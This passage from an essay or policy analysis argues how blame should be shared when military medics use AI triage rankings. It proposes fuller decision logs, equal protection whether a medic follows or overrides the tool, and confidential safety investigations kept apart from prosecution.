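Keeping the person nearest the patient responsible may also protect patients. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* warns that when many parties share responsibility, clinicians may feel less accountable and check the AI's advice less carefully. Patients seem to want a particular person to answer for their care. One interviewee in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* said that responsibility stays with whoever is "holding the knife".

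This argument works only for mistakes the medic could have avoided. Threatening to punish him for missing a bleed he could not have detected saves nobody. It may make him send every blast casualty to the surgeon, delaying surgery for those who need it most.

Investigators can also look beyond the medic, as the Nimrod inquiry and the Air France convictions show. But investigations can take years, and a medic may lose his post or his right to practise in the first few weeks. The moral crumple zone is best understood as a serious risk, particularly early on, rather than the outcome of every case.

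### Logs that cover more than the medic

A decision log can protect a medic by showing that the screen left out the patient's falling blood pressure, or that he had 40 seconds to decide between applying two tourniquets. It can also make him easy to blame. If the log records only the machine's ranking and the medic's response, every override of a correct ranking will look like the cause of the patient's death.

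A fairer log would also record the software version, its settings, the age of each reading and what the medic could see on the screen. The army should also record who approved the tool, which test results they had read and which warnings they passed on. Otherwise investigators will be able to trace the medic's conduct second by second but will have only a one-page approval form to show what everyone else did.

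*Augmentation or erosion?* supports a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and that "the system said so" should not count as a reason. The review cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor, and that the General Medical Council had received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. A medic under fire cannot write an explanation for each of eight casualties, but he could record a few words by voice when he overrides the ranking or follows it despite a warning sign.

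### Protecting good faith in both directions

An army could promise not to punish a medic merely because he followed a wrong ranking. That promise alone would make matters worse, because he could still be punished for wrongly overriding the tool. Protecting only overrides would create the opposite bias. If the rule protected him equally from punishment for either mistake, the threshold in the earlier calculation would return to 50%, and he could do what he thought best for the casualties.

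The protection should depend on what the medic did. A workable rule might cover any medic who used the time he had to check his patients, acted for medical reasons and recorded events honestly. It should not cover one who never checked his patients or who put prisoners last. Much of this already follows from the standard of care, but a written rule would tell a 20-year-old medic whether he is protected before he has to choose.

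Kentucky offers a stronger model. After Vaught's conviction alarmed nurses across the United States, it passed a 2024 law protecting health workers from criminal liability for mistakes in providing care, except for gross negligence and deliberate or similarly serious misconduct. A comparable change to the Uniform Code of Military Justice would end prosecutions of medics for simple negligence in treating patients. That seems right for triage, because commanders could still retrain a careless medic or stop him from treating people, and prosecutors could still charge him if he ignored a patient he knew was dying.

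### Separating learning from punishment

People are more likely to admit mistakes if what they say cannot be used to convict them. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force runs a safety investigation in which witnesses can speak in confidence, and a separate legal investigation with its own evidence and a public report. Since 2023, the law has given similar protection to what witnesses tell England's health safety investigators. A medic who could speak on these terms might admit that he had stopped checking the rankings weeks earlier because they were always right. The army needs to know that, but telling a prosecutor could incriminate him.

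Families may reasonably suspect that confidential inquiries hide the truth, so the investigators should publish what happened and what went wrong with the software, and keep only the witnesses' statements confidential. Prosecutors should still be able to charge crimes, but they would have to prove them with other evidence, such as the tablet's log.

Even when systems and individuals are investigated separately, the medic can still take the blame for a system's failures. The American military already holds separate inquiries into systems and individual clinicians after a death in its care, but only the clinicians can be reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank. If an official bought a triage tablet without reading its test results, the systems inquiry may record a "process failure" without naming the official. To avoid this, the systems inquiry should identify who made each important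 decision about the tool, and someone with authority over those people should have to respond to its findings.
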